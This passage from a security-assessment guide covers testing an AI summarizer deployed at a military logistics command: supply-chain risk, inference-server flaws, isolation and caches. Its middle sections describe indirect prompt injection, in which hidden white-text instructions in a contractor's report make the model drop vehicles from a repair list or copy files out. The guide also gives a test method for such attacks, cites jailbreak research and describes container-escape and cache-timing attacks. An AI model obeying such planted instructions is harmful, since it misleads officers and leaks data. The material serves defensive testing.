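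A contract gives better protection. The tailoring guide lists SR-8, the control on notification agreements with suppliers, for both models and hosts. It also calls for a new supply-chain review whenever a supplier releases updated functions. For the summarizer, the command could ask for a fixed version, notice before any change, and time to test the new version while the old one keeps running. The strongest arrangement is a copy on government-controlled servers, where government staff install each update and check its hash. The vendor then cannot alter the running copy, although it still decides what goes into the next version.

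### The Anthropic designation

In early 2026, the Department of Defense designated Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, a supply-chain risk. The dispute began over contract terms. According to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, the company wanted to bar the use of its models for mass surveillance of US citizens and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The department insisted that defence software be available for "all lawful purposes". Neither side's reported arguments were based on a backdoor or an altered file.

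The department acted under two laws, and the cases went to different courts. In August, a federal district judge in California called one designation "illegal and baseless" (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). On September 25, a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, ruled 2–1 for the government on the other, holding that the immediate exclusion was lawful under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The company could therefore win in California and remain excluded under that Act.

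Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit majority found ample support for the Pentagon's conclusion that continuing to build Claude into its systems posed a national-security risk. Judge Henderson dissented. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted by Bot Mutiny, the company argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also argues that the department skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The Computer & Communications Industry Association's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns of greater uncertainty for other contractors. Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major rulings in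 favour of the executive branch since 2018. The court had not decided whether to do so by November 20, when he wrote.

The dispute between the government and Anthropic raises the question of whether a vendor can change or restrict a model once it is running on a military network. An assessor can partly answer this by checking who holds the weights and who installs the updates. But every vendor of a closed model, including those that replaced Anthropic, has some control over the model because it trains the next version. Inspecting the weights would not settle whether this control becomes a risk when a vendor has already refused certain uses. The government could argue that it does, and the company could reply that refusing openly during negotiations is very different from sabotaging a product.

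The practical effects came well before the appeals ruling. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters on September 10 that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models and that he expected the rest to follow by the end of the month. He called the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute. For unclassified work, the department added OpenAI's ChatGPT and the Grok models to GenAI.mil, its internal AI portal, on August 31, alongside Google's Gemini. All three are cleared for impact level 5, the level the command chose for its summarizer. But the command could not have switched to them immediately, because other software could not connect to the portal's models, according to one official who spoke to Vincent.

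If the summarizer had used Claude, the command would have had to find another model, gather new evidence and retest the summaries while its staff went back to reading the reports themselves. A command can shorten that disruption by keeping a second supplier's model assessed and ready to install. It also needs an up-to-date record of which applications depend on each supplier, including those that use a model through a contractor's product.

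## Attacking the running model through its interface

Once the summarizer is running, an attacker can work through its interface without touching the model file. An attacker who can reach the inference endpoint can send it queries or malformed data, while one who cannot can still write a maintenance report and wait for a clerk to upload it. A cyber test team should try both routes. Much of what the team attacks first is ordinary web software, which testers already know how to examine.

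### Four kinds of test

An authorization package may describe any of these activities as "testing", although each answers a different question.

| Test | What the testers do | A question it could answer |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability scan | Run a tool that compares software versions and settings with known flaws | Does the inference server have a published flaw? |
| Penetration test | Attack an agreed part of the system for an agreed time and try to turn flaws into access | Can someone without an account read the reports? |
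| Red-team exercise | Pursue a goal as a particular adversary would, often without warning the defenders | Could a hostile contractor get hold of readiness data, and would anyone notice? |
| Accuracy test | Compare the model's answers on ordinary tasks with answers from experts | How often does a summary omit a fault? |

An assessor can infer little about the other tests from a good result on one. The summarizer might catch 98 percent of the faults in a set of ordinary reports and still reveal every report to an outsider. The DoD tailoring guide requires teams both to confirm that the model performs within accepted limits and to test AI in a realistic, contested environment to confirm that the protections work.

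In AI work, "red teaming" often means having people look for bad answers. In January 2025, the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced the results of such an exercise in military medicine. More than 200 clinicians and health analysts tried three language models on tasks that included summarizing clinical notes, and they reported over 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases. The exercise produced useful evidence about the models' answers, but the participants did not try to break into servers. The total also can't be converted into a success rate without the number of attempts.

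Penetration testing (CA-8) can be overlooked because the guide lists it among the priorities for development, for both the model and the infrastructure layer, but not in the table for systems in use. That table does include vulnerability scanning. According to Kressel and colleagues, NIST's baselines include penetration testing only for high-impact systems. The department takes its baselines from a different document, so the assessor should check that document before assuming that anyone has to attack the finished application. The September 2026 instruction on software requires adversarial testing of running applications, which gives the assessor a firmer basis for insisting on penetration testing.

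### How an inference server handles a query

A query passes through several pieces of software before the model produces a word:

1. The web layer accepts the connection and checks the sender's credentials, if the administrators have set up such a check.
2. The server reads the query, which may contain text, attachments and settings such as the maximum length of the answer. Some servers also fetch files from addresses given in the query.
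3. The server joins the application's instructions, the user's question and any retrieved passages into one sequence, and splits it into word pieces.
4. The sequence waits in a queue. The model then processes it on a GPU alongside other users' queries, and the intermediate results take up memory until the answer is complete.
5. The model produces the answer one word piece at a time until it finishes or reaches the limit.
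6. The server returns the answer or an error message and writes a log entry.

In step 2, ordinary code handles data that an attacker may have chosen. A flaw there can give the attacker control of the server even if the model works as intended, so a test team usually begins with the checks around the model.

| Check and related control | What the tester tries | What counts as a finding |
|---|---|---|
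| Authentication (IA-2) | Query every address on the server without a credential, then with an expired one | Any address responds, apart from a basic health check |
| Per-user permissions (AC-3) | Ask, as one user, for another user's files or conversations | The server returns them |
| Input limits (SI-10) | Send overlong text, damaged images and unexpected types of data | The server crashes or accepts a type that the application does not need |
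| Rate limits (SC-5) | Send queries as fast as possible from one account, then from several | Other users' queries fail or slow down beyond an agreed limit |
| Error messages (SI-11) | Cause errors deliberately and read the replies | A reply contains memory addresses, file paths or other users' text |
| Management functions (CM-7) | Look for addresses that load models or change settings | An ordinary account can use one |
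| Logging (AU-2) | Carry out several attacks, then ask the defenders what they saw | Nobody can tell which account was responsible |

Permissions and logging often fail together. The summarizer's web application knows which clerk is logged in, but it may send every query to the inference server from a single service account. The server then treats all users alike, and its log identifies only the application. A tester who can query the server directly can get everything the service account can get. To trace an attack, the command needs a shared number that links each entry in the application's log to one in the server's.

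### A flaw in vLLM that took two attempts to fix

vLLM is a widely used open-source inference server. NVD's *CVE-2026-22778*, an entry from February 2026, describes a flaw that involved error messages and input handling. When a user sent vLLM an invalid image, the error message included the address of a piece of data in the server's memory. Operating systems place such data at random addresses so that attackers do not know where to aim. The leak reduced the number of possibilities from about 4 billion to about 8.

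An attacker could combine this leak with a second flaw, in the software that decodes video. Certain files made the decoder write more data than its allotted memory could hold, overwriting whatever was stored next to it. Together the two flaws let an outsider run commands on the server. How much the outsider could reach from there would depend on how well the military command had isolated the server. The flaws affected versions from 0.8.3 up to but not including 0.14.1, and the severity score was 9.8 out of 10. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* rates the problem as critical because the attacker needs neither an account nor any action by a user.

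Authentication would not have stopped this attack. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026), vLLM's default installation requires no credentials. Administrators can turn on an access key, but one of the server's addresses processed the malicious query before checking the key. A tester who checked only the main address would have seen it reject queries without a key and recorded a pass, which is why the table above uses the words "every address".

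The faulty decoder was also hard to detect from outside. vLLM passed the downloaded video to OpenCV, an image library that contains its own copy of FFmpeg, a video program. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-565* (2026) traces the faulty decoder to that copy. Dependency scans usually miss such bundled copies, but once the CVE had appeared, a scan could still flag vLLM itself by its version number.

Only servers running a model that accepts video were vulnerable. The summarizer handles text, so its team could have justified leaving the finding open for a few days while it tested the update. If someone had later installed a model that also accepts video, the same server would have become vulnerable without any change to its software.

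The first fix removed memory addresses from error messages in four places. In June 2026, GitLab's *CVE-2026-54236* (2026) reported that other parts of the server still returned them, including the part that lets programs written for Anthropic's interface use vLLM. It listed every version up to 0.23.0 as affected, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-54236* (2026) gives 0.23.1rc0, a trial release, as the first corrected version. To run commands, an attacker would still need a second flaw, such as the one in the decoder. But a military command that had installed 0.14.1, retested one endpoint and closed the entry in its plan of action and milestones (POA&M) would have closed it too early.

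### Small flaws that combine, and features nobody needs

NVIDIA's Triton is another common inference server. In August 2025, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23319* described a flaw in the part of Triton that runs Python models. A crafted query could write data outside its assigned memory, which might let an attacker run code. Tenable's *CVE-2025-23320* described a related flaw, in which a very large query could exceed a memory limit and cause the server to disclose information. The security company Wiz found that attackers could chain these flaws with a third to take over the server. NVIDIA fixed all three in version 25.07.

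The third flaw scored only 5.9, according to BeyondMachines' *Vulnerability chain in NVIDIA Triton Inference Server enables complete AI server takeover*. That is below the tailoring guide's threshold for fixing or justifying findings, so a team that sorted its scan by severity could have left this flaw until routine patching. A penetration test is better suited to finding such chains, because testers will use a minor leak if it helps them get in.

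More flaws followed in the autumn of 2026. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-111391* (2026) reports one in the SGLang server, and its entry on CVE-2026-137657 (2026) reports one in LMDeploy. *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0* (Ferris, 2026) reports another in vLLM. *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* (Faisal, 2026) describes a flaw in llama.cpp, a program that many people use to run models on their own machines.

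| Server | Where the flaw was | What an attacker could do | Affected versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGLang | A function that evaluates filters | Run Python code | 0.5.10 to 0.5.22 |
| vLLM | Support for Nemotron-VL, a family of models | Exhaust the server's memory | 0.10.2 to 0.24.x |
| LMDeploy | A proxy address for preparing connections | Exhaust the server's memory | 0.9.0 to 0.18.0 |
| llama.cpp | An optional component that spreads work over several machines | Crash the server or run code | Builds b11450 to b12657 |

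vLLM's developers fixed their flaw in version 0.25.0, and llama.cpp's developers fixed theirs in build b12658. A text summarizer on one server needs neither the Nemotron-VL support nor the llama.cpp component, and the same goes for video decoding. The command could have avoided several of these flaws by turning off features it did not use, which is what the control on least functionality (CM-7) requires. A tester can check this by listing every address and network port on which the server responds, and asking the team why each one is there.

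An older vLLM flaw shows that turning off features and checking credentials also protect against the command's own users. vLLM can accept prompt embeddings, lists of numbers that a program sends in place of text. From version 0.10.2 until 0.11.1, the server did not check these lists properly. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2018*, anyone with access to the interface could crash the server and possibly run code on it. The clerks who use the summarizer have no reason to send embeddings, so the server should refuse them.

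Attackers use flaws of this kind. In September 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency added seven flaws to its list of those under active attack, including flaws in the LiteLLM gateway and in Starlette, a Python library for building web services (eSecurity Planet, *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure*, 2026). In October, *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool* (Palmer, 2026) reported two high-risk flaws in LiteLLM. A gateway deserves at least as much testing as the server behind it, because it often holds the access keys for several models.

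### Attacks that use ordinary queries

An attacker may also do harm with queries that the server handles correctly. The tailoring guide lists 23 threats to AI systems in use, including "Invert Model" and "Cost Harvesting". Many overlap, and most of those that involve queries fall into five groups.

| Attack | How a team can test it | What counts as a finding |
|---|---|---|
| Model extraction: copying a model by collecting its answers | Send thousands of queries from one account and train a substitute on the answers | The substitute does the job almost as well, and no limit or alert stopped the collection |
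| Inference of training data | Check whether the model recognizes or completes records from its training | It does so clearly more often than for similar records it never saw |
| Evasion: disguising content so that the model misreads it | Alter reports in ways that a human reader would ignore | The summary omits a fault that it mentioned before the change |
| Denial of service | Send the most demanding queries that the server accepts | Other users wait longer than the agreed limit |
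| Running up costs | Send the same queries from an account with a spending cap | Spending passes the cap before anyone receives an alert |

Model extraction hardly matters while the command uses an open-weight model as published, since an attacker can download it. It matters more once the command has trained the model on its own reports. A substitute model also lets an attacker practise, which is why the guide lists "Train Proxy Model" and "Verify Attack" as threats. If the target is an unmodified open-weight model, the attacker can practise on an exact copy from the start.

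Inference of training data is also a concern mainly after fine-tuning. The team can test for it by planting a secret. Before training a trial copy of the model, the team adds an invented sentence containing a random six-digit part number to a few reports. After training, it gives the model the start of the sentence and ranks all one million possible numbers by the probability the model assigns to each. If the model has learned nothing about the planted number, the chance that the number ranks in the top ten is 1 in 100,000. A number that does rank there has almost certainly been memorized, and the model may have memorized real part numbers too. The team should plant several secrets, because a model remembers some sentences more easily than others.

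To test evasion, the testers might take 100 reports with known brake faults, make small changes to each, and compare the summaries before and after. They could misspell a word, put an invisible character inside it, or mention the fault only in an image caption. Kressel and colleagues say that carefully crafted malicious input is difficult to prevent. For the related threat of manipulated documents, they suggest that people check a sample of the results. For the summarizer, a mechanic could read the full text of one report in fifty.

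Rate limits are a common weak point in tests for denial of service and cost. If a normal summary is 500 tokens long but the server allows answers of up to 32,000, one malicious query can produce 64 times the normal output. An attacker limited to ten queries a minute could then produce as much output as 640 normal queries a minute. This would slow the summarizer for everyone on hardware the command owns. On a cloud service that adds machines automatically, it might raise the bill without slowing the summarizer. The server should therefore limit each user's total tokens as well as the number of queries.

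The guide also warns that hostile queries can increase the work of monitoring. A test team can examine this by flooding the application with harmless but suspicious-looking queries, hiding one real attack among them, and seeing whether the analysts find it.

### Prompt injection through documents and tools

Prompt injection happens when a model receives text as data but follows it as an instruction. It is possible because the server joins the application's instructions, the user's question and the retrieved passages into one sequence. Developers train models to give some parts of the sequence priority over others, but the server has no mechanism that enforces that priority.

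Suppose a contractor hides an instruction in a maintenance report, in white text on a white background, telling any AI system to describe the contractor's repairs as complete. A clerk uploads the report, and the application adds it to the retrieval store. A month later, an officer who has never seen the report asks which vehicles are still waiting for repairs. The application retrieves the contractor's passage, the model follows the hidden instruction, and the officer receives a list with vehicles missing.

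If the model can call tools, a hidden sentence might also tell it to open a file on another unit's vehicles and save the contents in a folder the contractor can read. Any file the model opens can carry further instructions.

Kressel and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection. In direct injection, the attacker types the instructions into the application, which is a serious risk when the application has more access than the person using it. A clerk who is allowed to read only one unit's reports could persuade the model to fetch another's. For both kinds, Kressel and colleagues warn that malicious text can come from any data source the organization does not control, which limits how well any safeguard can work. The tailoring guide lists only "Injection Attacks", a term that also covers older methods such as inserting database commands, so an assessor has to ask whether the test team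 tried hidden instructions.

To test the summarizer for indirect injection, the team could proceed as follows:

1. It takes the role of a contractor, who can submit a report but has no account.
2. It hides a harmless instruction in a report, such as an order to save an empty file with an unusual name.
3. Another tester asks the summarizer ordinary questions that should cause it to retrieve the report.
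4. The team checks the tool log for an attempt to save the file, and checks the document library for the file itself.
5. It repeats the test with different wording, positions and file types, and then with each of the other tools.

The team should not rely on the text of the answer, because a model can call a tool without mentioning it. If the log shows an attempt but the library contains no file, the model followed the instruction and another protection stopped the action. The attempt is still worth recording, but it is much less serious than a completed action. If the model neither mentions the instruction nor calls a tool, the team has learned only that this wording failed.

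### Filtering text and limiting permissions

A filter that removes suspicious instructions from reports stops many simple attacks, but an attacker can rephrase an instruction, translate it, or split it between two paragraphs. A strict filter would also reject many genuine maintenance reports, because they are full of instructions such as "replace the pads before further use".

In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions published attacks on 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, including filters. They adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them. The developers of most of these defences had originally reported attack success rates close to zero because they had tested against fixed sets of known attacks.

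Limiting permissions is more dependable because it does not require anything to recognize an attack. When the model asks to open a file, ordinary code checks whether the user who asked the question may read that file. The answer is the same however persuasive the hidden instruction was. Kressel and colleagues recommend limiting what tools can do, what they can access and how far they can act alone, with human approval for actions and a further permission check in the system that receives each request. For the summarizer, that could mean these rules:

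- The tool that opens files uses the permissions of the person asking, not those of the service account.
- The tool that saves files can create a new summary in that person's own folder but cannot overwrite or share anything.
- The person must approve any other action after seeing exactly what it would do.

These rules are also easier to test than a filter. The team can replace the model with a short script, without having to find a prompt that fools the model. The script makes every forbidden request, such as opening another unit's file or overwriting a report. If the application refuses every request, the rules hold for those requests no matter which model the command installs later. The team would have to retest a filter for each new model and each new attack.

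A model with tight permissions can still give false answers, as it did when it read the contractor's hidden sentence in the earlier example. Human approval is a weaker safeguard when people see fifty requests a day and click through them. Tight permissions also make an application less useful, because clerks have to copy text by hand if the summarizer cannot save files. It therefore makes sense to keep a filter as an extra layer and to have people check important summaries against the original reports. But if the command has time for only one improvement before connecting the summarizer, it should restrict the summarizer's tools.

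In spring 2025, the security company Gray Swan ran the largest public test of such attacks, a competition in which participants attacked 22 AI agents (models that can use tools) in 44 realistic settings. Of about 1.8 million attempts, more than 60,000, or a little over 3 percent, caused an agent to break its rules, for instance by retrieving data without authorization.

Attackers can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 3 percent chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. Attacks that worked on one agent often worked on others. Developers have since replaced most of those models, so an assessment of a current model should not use the 3 percent rate. The calculation still applies to any application that lets an attacker keep trying.

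### What 300 failed attacks establish

Suppose the test team makes 300 attempts to inject an instruction into the summarizer, and all of them fail. The true success rate could still be above zero. If that rate is p, one attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and 300 independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)³⁰⁰. To find the highest rate that reasonably fits the result, statisticians ask which p would make 300 failures only 5 percent likely:

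(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1 percent.

If every attempt in a test series fails, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives an approximate upper limit on the true success rate, with 95 percent confidence. This means that if the true rate were higher than the limit, at least 95 out of 100 such test series would have included a success.

| Attempts, all failed | Highest likely success rate | Possible successes in 100,000 attacks |
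|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 9,500 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

The 300 failures are therefore compatible with up to 1,000 successes in 100,000 malicious queries. The true figure may be far lower, and most of the summarizer's real queries will not be attacks. But an authorizing official who reads "no successful attacks" should know that the test could not have distinguished a success rate of zero from one of half a percent, because at that rate all 300 attempts would still fail about 22 percent of the time.

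The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. Teams often write 10 attacks and produce 30 variations of each by changing a few words. If the variations of an attack succeed or fail together, the team has effectively made only 10 attempts, and the highest likely rate is about 26 percent. Sending one prompt 300 times does not help, because it measures only how the model responds to that prompt. An assessor should ask how many distinct attacks the team tried.

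Even a carefully calculated limit is less reliable against adaptive attackers, who change their approach after each failure. The 1 percent figure describes attacks like those the testers chose, in the same proportions, and an attacker can choose others. Suppose 1 in every 1,000 possible phrasings of an instruction always works on the summarizer. A team that tried 300 phrasings at random would have about a 74 percent chance (0.999³⁰⁰) of missing all the working ones. It would then correctly report a limit of 1 percent, since the true average is 0.1 percent, but an attacker who found a working phrasing would succeed every time.

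The attacker, however, can download the same open-weight model and try thousands of phrasings without the command seeing the failures. After finding one that works, the attacker puts it into every report. The success rate is then close to 100 percent, even though the summarizer has not changed since the test. The attacker's copy would lack the command's own instructions and filters, so some phrasings that work on the copy would fail on the real system, but the attacker needs only one that works on both.

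More trials of the same kind would not solve this problem. The test team should instead work as the attacker would, with a copy of the model, knowledge of the defences, and time to adjust its attacks after each failure. Its report should describe that effort, for example "two testers, ten working days, full knowledge of the filter, no completed action". No formula can convert this description into a probability, but it gives the authorizing official a better idea of how hard someone would have to work than a count of 300 failed attacks does.

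## Isolating the inference endpoint

No test can rule out that someone will eventually take over the inference server, so the logistics command also has to limit what an intruder could do next. An assessor can judge its isolation by one question: if an attacker controls the server, what can they reach from it? They might want to reach:

- the outside network, to send stolen reports to themselves;
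- other applications on the same machine, such as a personnel database;
- other users of the same model, whose queries pass through the same memory.

A barrier against one kind of leak may not prevent the others. A server without an internet connection can still reveal one clerk's report to another clerk. The server also has to read every query to answer it, so an intruder who controls the server can read the queries too, however well the command has isolated the server.

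The DoD tailoring guide lists four controls that directly concern isolation. For systems in use, it marks each for both the infrastructure layer and the model.

| Control | What it could mean for the summarizer |
|---|---|
| SC-3, security function isolation | The programs that check permissions and store logs run apart from the inference server, so an intruder there cannot switch them off |
| SC-4, information in shared system resources | Memory and caches do not carry one user's text to another |
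| SC-7(5), deny by default and allow by exception | The network blocks every connection that the security plan does not list |
| CM-7, least functionality | The server has no ports, programs or features that it does not need |

The guide leaves out zero trust, an approach that verifies the identity and permissions behind every request, including requests from inside the network. The department excluded it because it helps protect data whether or not AI is involved. An assessor therefore needs another source for how strictly the parts of an AI application should check one another.

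### Testing each barrier from the inside

An assessor needs to try each barrier from the position an intruder would have, on a copy of the system.

| Barrier | Test | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Network segment, a part of the network with its own entry and exit rules | From the inference container, try to reach a machine in a neighbouring segment | The machine receives the connection |
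| Outbound traffic denied by default | From the container, try to contact a server that the testers run outside, using several ports and protocols | The testers' server receives anything |
| Separate service accounts | Try the inference server's credentials on the retrieval store and the document library | Either one accepts them |
| Read-only weights | As the server's account, try to overwrite, rename and replace a test model | Any attempt succeeds |
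| Container | From inside, look for the host's files and other applications' processes, and try to start a new container | The tester finds or starts one |
| Virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system | With administrator rights inside it, try to reach the host's management service and neighbouring virtual machines | Either responds |
| Dedicated or partitioned GPU | Write a known pattern to GPU memory from one application and search for it from another | The pattern turns up |

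The tester should try to connect out from the container as well as read the configuration. In Kubernetes, a widely used program for managing containers, an administrator can save a rule that blocks outbound traffic and see no error, even if the installed network software does not enforce such rules. The connection may also fail only because the target is switched off, so the tester should first check that a permitted machine can reach it.

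Two routes open to an intruder are easy to overlook. Cloud servers often have an internal address from which programs, including an intruder's, can request credentials. An intruder can also hide data in name lookups, the requests that turn a name such as a website's into a network address. The local name service forwards the lookup to whoever runs the outside name, so the stolen data leaves the network even though the server never contacts the internet directly.

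Some machine-learning libraries contact outside services to download files or report usage. If the network blocks these attempts, the server may hang at start-up, and a hurried administrator may open the firewall to get it working. The team should store the files locally and turn off usage reporting, even when the firewall already blocks it. If a library tries to send a report every hour, analysts get used to seeing blocked connections from the server and may overlook an intruder's.

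### The summarizer's permitted connections

The command's web application can handle the files and searches, which leaves the inference server with very little to connect to.

| Starts the connection | Receives it | Purpose | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk's browser | Web application | Questions and uploads | Logged-in staff only |
| Web application | Inference server | Prompts, with answers returned on the same connection | One port, and only with the web application's credentials |
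| Web application | Retrieval store | Searches | Only passages the clerk may read |
| Web application | Document library | Opening reports and saving summaries | The clerk's own permissions |
| Inference server | Log collector | Log entries | May add entries but not read or delete them |
| Administrators' gateway | Inference host | Maintenance | Named administrators |
| Anything else | Anything else | None | Blocked, with an alert |

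The weights do not appear in the table because the host attaches them to the container as a read-only folder. If the document library were outside the authorization boundary, the guide would also require an interconnection security agreement describing the link. These agreements are meant partly to keep the organization's defenders from mistaking the AI system's normal activity for an attack. A link to a network with a different classification would need a cross-domain solution as well.

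Suppose an intruder takes over the inference server with a malformed query and can read every prompt that arrives. They try to send the prompts to a machine on the internet, but the outbound rule blocks the connection and raises an alert. They can't send them out through name lookups either, because the server needs only the log collector's address and the team has removed its access to the name service. The intruder can add false log entries but can't erase those already sent to the collector.

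The intruder next tries to reach the retrieval store, but the network blocks the connection, and the server's account has no rights there anyway. They then try to replace the model weights so that their influence will survive a restart, but the folder is read-only. When an administrator restarts the container from its original image, the intruder's changes inside it disappear, but the flaw that let them in remains.

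The intruder's best remaining route is through the inference server's responses. The web application accepts text and tool requests from the server, and the intruder can forge both. When a clerk asks a question, the intruder can request any report that the clerk is allowed to open, and the web application will return its contents for the model to read. After a week, the intruder could have collected much of what the users are collectively allowed to see. The rule on clerks' permissions blocks access to anything else, and a limit on files per question would slow the collection.

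Getting the reports out is harder. An outsider has no connection through which to receive them, but an accomplice with an account could find the stolen text in an answer to an ordinary question. The firewall would not detect this, because it would look like normal traffic between permitted machines. The command's best chance of noticing would be the tool log, if someone asks why sixty files were opened to answer a question about one truck.

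The intruder may also try to break out of the container. With administrator rights on the host, the intruder could switch off any firewall running there, so the cloud network should enforce the outbound rule from outside the machine.

### Containers that share a GPU driver

Containers on the same machine share the core of its operating system, so they are a weaker barrier than virtual machines. AI containers usually also need access to the host's GPU driver. For NVIDIA GPUs, the NVIDIA Container Toolkit sets up this access each time a container starts, using administrator rights on the host.

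Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes how a malicious container image could use that moment to take over the host. The flaw, CVE-2025-23266, worked as follows:

1. The image contained an environment variable, a setting that programs can inherit, telling Linux to load an extra library into any program that started.
2. The toolkit's set-up program inherited this setting from the image, although it ran on the host.
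3. The set-up program was working from the container's own folder, where it found the attacker's library and loaded it.
4. The attacker's code then ran with full control of the host.

The attacker needed only a three-line build file and the library. On a machine shared by several customers, they could have stolen or altered all the other customers' data and models. The flaw scored 9.0 out of 10 for severity and affected toolkit versions up to 1.17.7. Wiz reported it to NVIDIA on May 17, 2025, and NVIDIA published its security bulletin on July 15. Version 1.17.8 fixed the flaw, and administrators who could not update at once could turn off the vulnerable set-up step.

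The attack happens when a container starts, so someone who had only taken over the running summarizer could not have used this flaw directly. They would have needed to get a malicious image onto the host, as the attackers who infected LiteLLM's official images in October 2026 could have done. Blocking internet access would not have prevented the escape. Wiz says that internet exposure does not affect how urgently a host needs this fix, and advises starting with hosts that run images from untrusted or public sources.

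The toolkit has had similar problems before and since. The Hacker News (2025) lists two earlier flaws, with scores of 9.0 and 8.3, that could also have led to complete takeover of the host. On July 1, 2026, NVIDIA disclosed another, which scored 8.5 and affected versions up to 1.19.0, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026). This flaw is a race condition that lets an attacker swap something after the toolkit checks it but before the toolkit uses it. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* lists 1.19.1 as the corrected version and offers no workaround that meets the company's standards, so administrators have to update.

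Given this record, relying on the container alone would be unwise. Wiz recommends at least one stronger barrier, such as a virtual machine. If the summarizer has a virtual machine to itself, an intruder who escapes the container gains control of a machine that holds only the summarizer. A rented cloud server is often a virtual machine already, but this helps only if the command keeps its personnel database on a different one. Instead of searching for a way out of the container, the test team can start with administrator rights on the machine and record what it can reach. That result will still be useful when researchers find the next flaw in the toolkit.

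The command also has to decide whether the summarizer should share a GPU. Some GPUs can partition their memory and processors in hardware, which is safer than letting applications take turns on the whole device. But the partitions may still depend on the same driver. A dedicated GPU avoids most of these questions but may sit idle at night.

Even on a dedicated GPU, a program's data may stay in memory until something overwrites it. Clearing the memory between applications does not separate the summarizer's users, because an inference server typically reserves one large block and reuses it for everyone. The server's own code then determines whether one clerk's text can end up in another's answer. To check for such leaks, the test team can give one account reports with unique invented part numbers, run many queries from a second account at the same time, and search the second account's answers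 and error messages for those numbers.

### Caches shared between users

Kressel and colleagues argue that processing sensitive information cannot cause a leak if the model runs locally and stays unchanged. This is a fair point about the weights, but the server running the model may keep temporary data from each query.

The key-value (KV) cache, for example, can reveal parts of other users' prompts. It stores intermediate results that the model calculates for each token, or word piece, as it reads a prompt. If another prompt begins with the same text, the server can reuse those results and start answering sooner. An attacker can exploit this by sending a guess at the opening of someone else's prompt. If the first word of the answer arrives unusually fast, someone has probably sent that text recently.

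vLLM had this problem before version 0.9.0, according to CVELogic's *CVE-2025-46570* (2025). OSV (2025) reports how well response times distinguished cached text from new text, on the AUC scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With a shared opening of one token the score was 0.57, but with eight tokens it was 0.99. The attacker needs no special access. *CachePrune*'s threat model assumes only an ordinary user's account and the public tool that splits text into tokens (*CachePrune* (2026) adopts this assumption from earlier work).

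OSV's *CVE-2025-46570* (2025) rates the flaw at only 2.6 out of 10, well below the tailoring guide's threshold for fixing or justifying findings. It could matter more for the summarizer. Maintenance reports follow a template, so an attacker may already know everything in an opening line except the number of vehicles out of action, and could try each number in turn. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) cites three independent attacks that reconstructed other users' prompts with 100 percent success. A busy server would make the timing harder to read, but the command should not rely on that.

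The paper traces all three attacks to the same mistake. The server looks up cached results by the text alone, regardless of who sent it. The paper proposes including the user's identity in the lookup. vLLM lets an application do something similar by attaching a salt, an extra value, to each query, so that only queries with the same salt share cached results. The application has to supply the salt, so if the summarizer's web application sends all queries without one, the clerks will still share cached results after the newer server is installed.

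*Mirage* (2026) notes that separate caches end this kind of interaction between users but lose the speed gained from sharing. *CachePrune* tries to keep some of that speed by sharing only text that is not sensitive, which works only as well as the system recognizes sensitive text. Full separation would slow the summarizer only slightly. If its standard instructions take up 1,000 tokens and a typical report 20,000, sharing the instructions between clerks would save less than 5 percent of the input processing.

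To test the separation, one tester could send 200 different invented reports. A second tester, using another account, then sends the same 200 reports and 200 new ones of similar length, in random order, and records the time until each answer begins. The second tester can use each report only once, because sending it adds it to that tester's own cache. If the caches are separate, the times should not distinguish the two groups better than chance, which for these sample sizes means an AUC between about 0.44 and 0.56. A pass would not rule out every timing leak. *Mirage* cites other attacks that use the lengths of tokens in encrypted answers, or the timing of a technique that speeds up generation.

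### Agents that need many connections

The summarizer is fairly easy to isolate because it needs few connections. An agent that reads maintenance reports, checks the parts inventory, orders parts, updates the repair schedule and emails contractors would be harder to isolate, because each task needs a connection that the command would otherwise block. The agent would also have access to readiness data and a way to send messages out, while reading text from contractors, who could hide instructions in it.

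In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six agencies from five countries, including the US National Security Agency (NSA), recommend using agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Read literally, that advice would rule out this agent, because the reports are controlled unclassified information and the command treats them as mission-critical. The document is guidance, so an authorizing official could still approve the agent, but should have to explain why. An NSA press release encourages organizations in the defence sector to adopt the recommended protections.

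Narrow tool permissions matter even more for this agent than for the summarizer. The guidance describes a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to finances, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments through the agent. The logs look normal because a trusted account made every request. This is a confused deputy attack, in which someone with few rights gets a program with more rights to act for them. If the agent could only draft payments, the attacker could not have used it to approve them.

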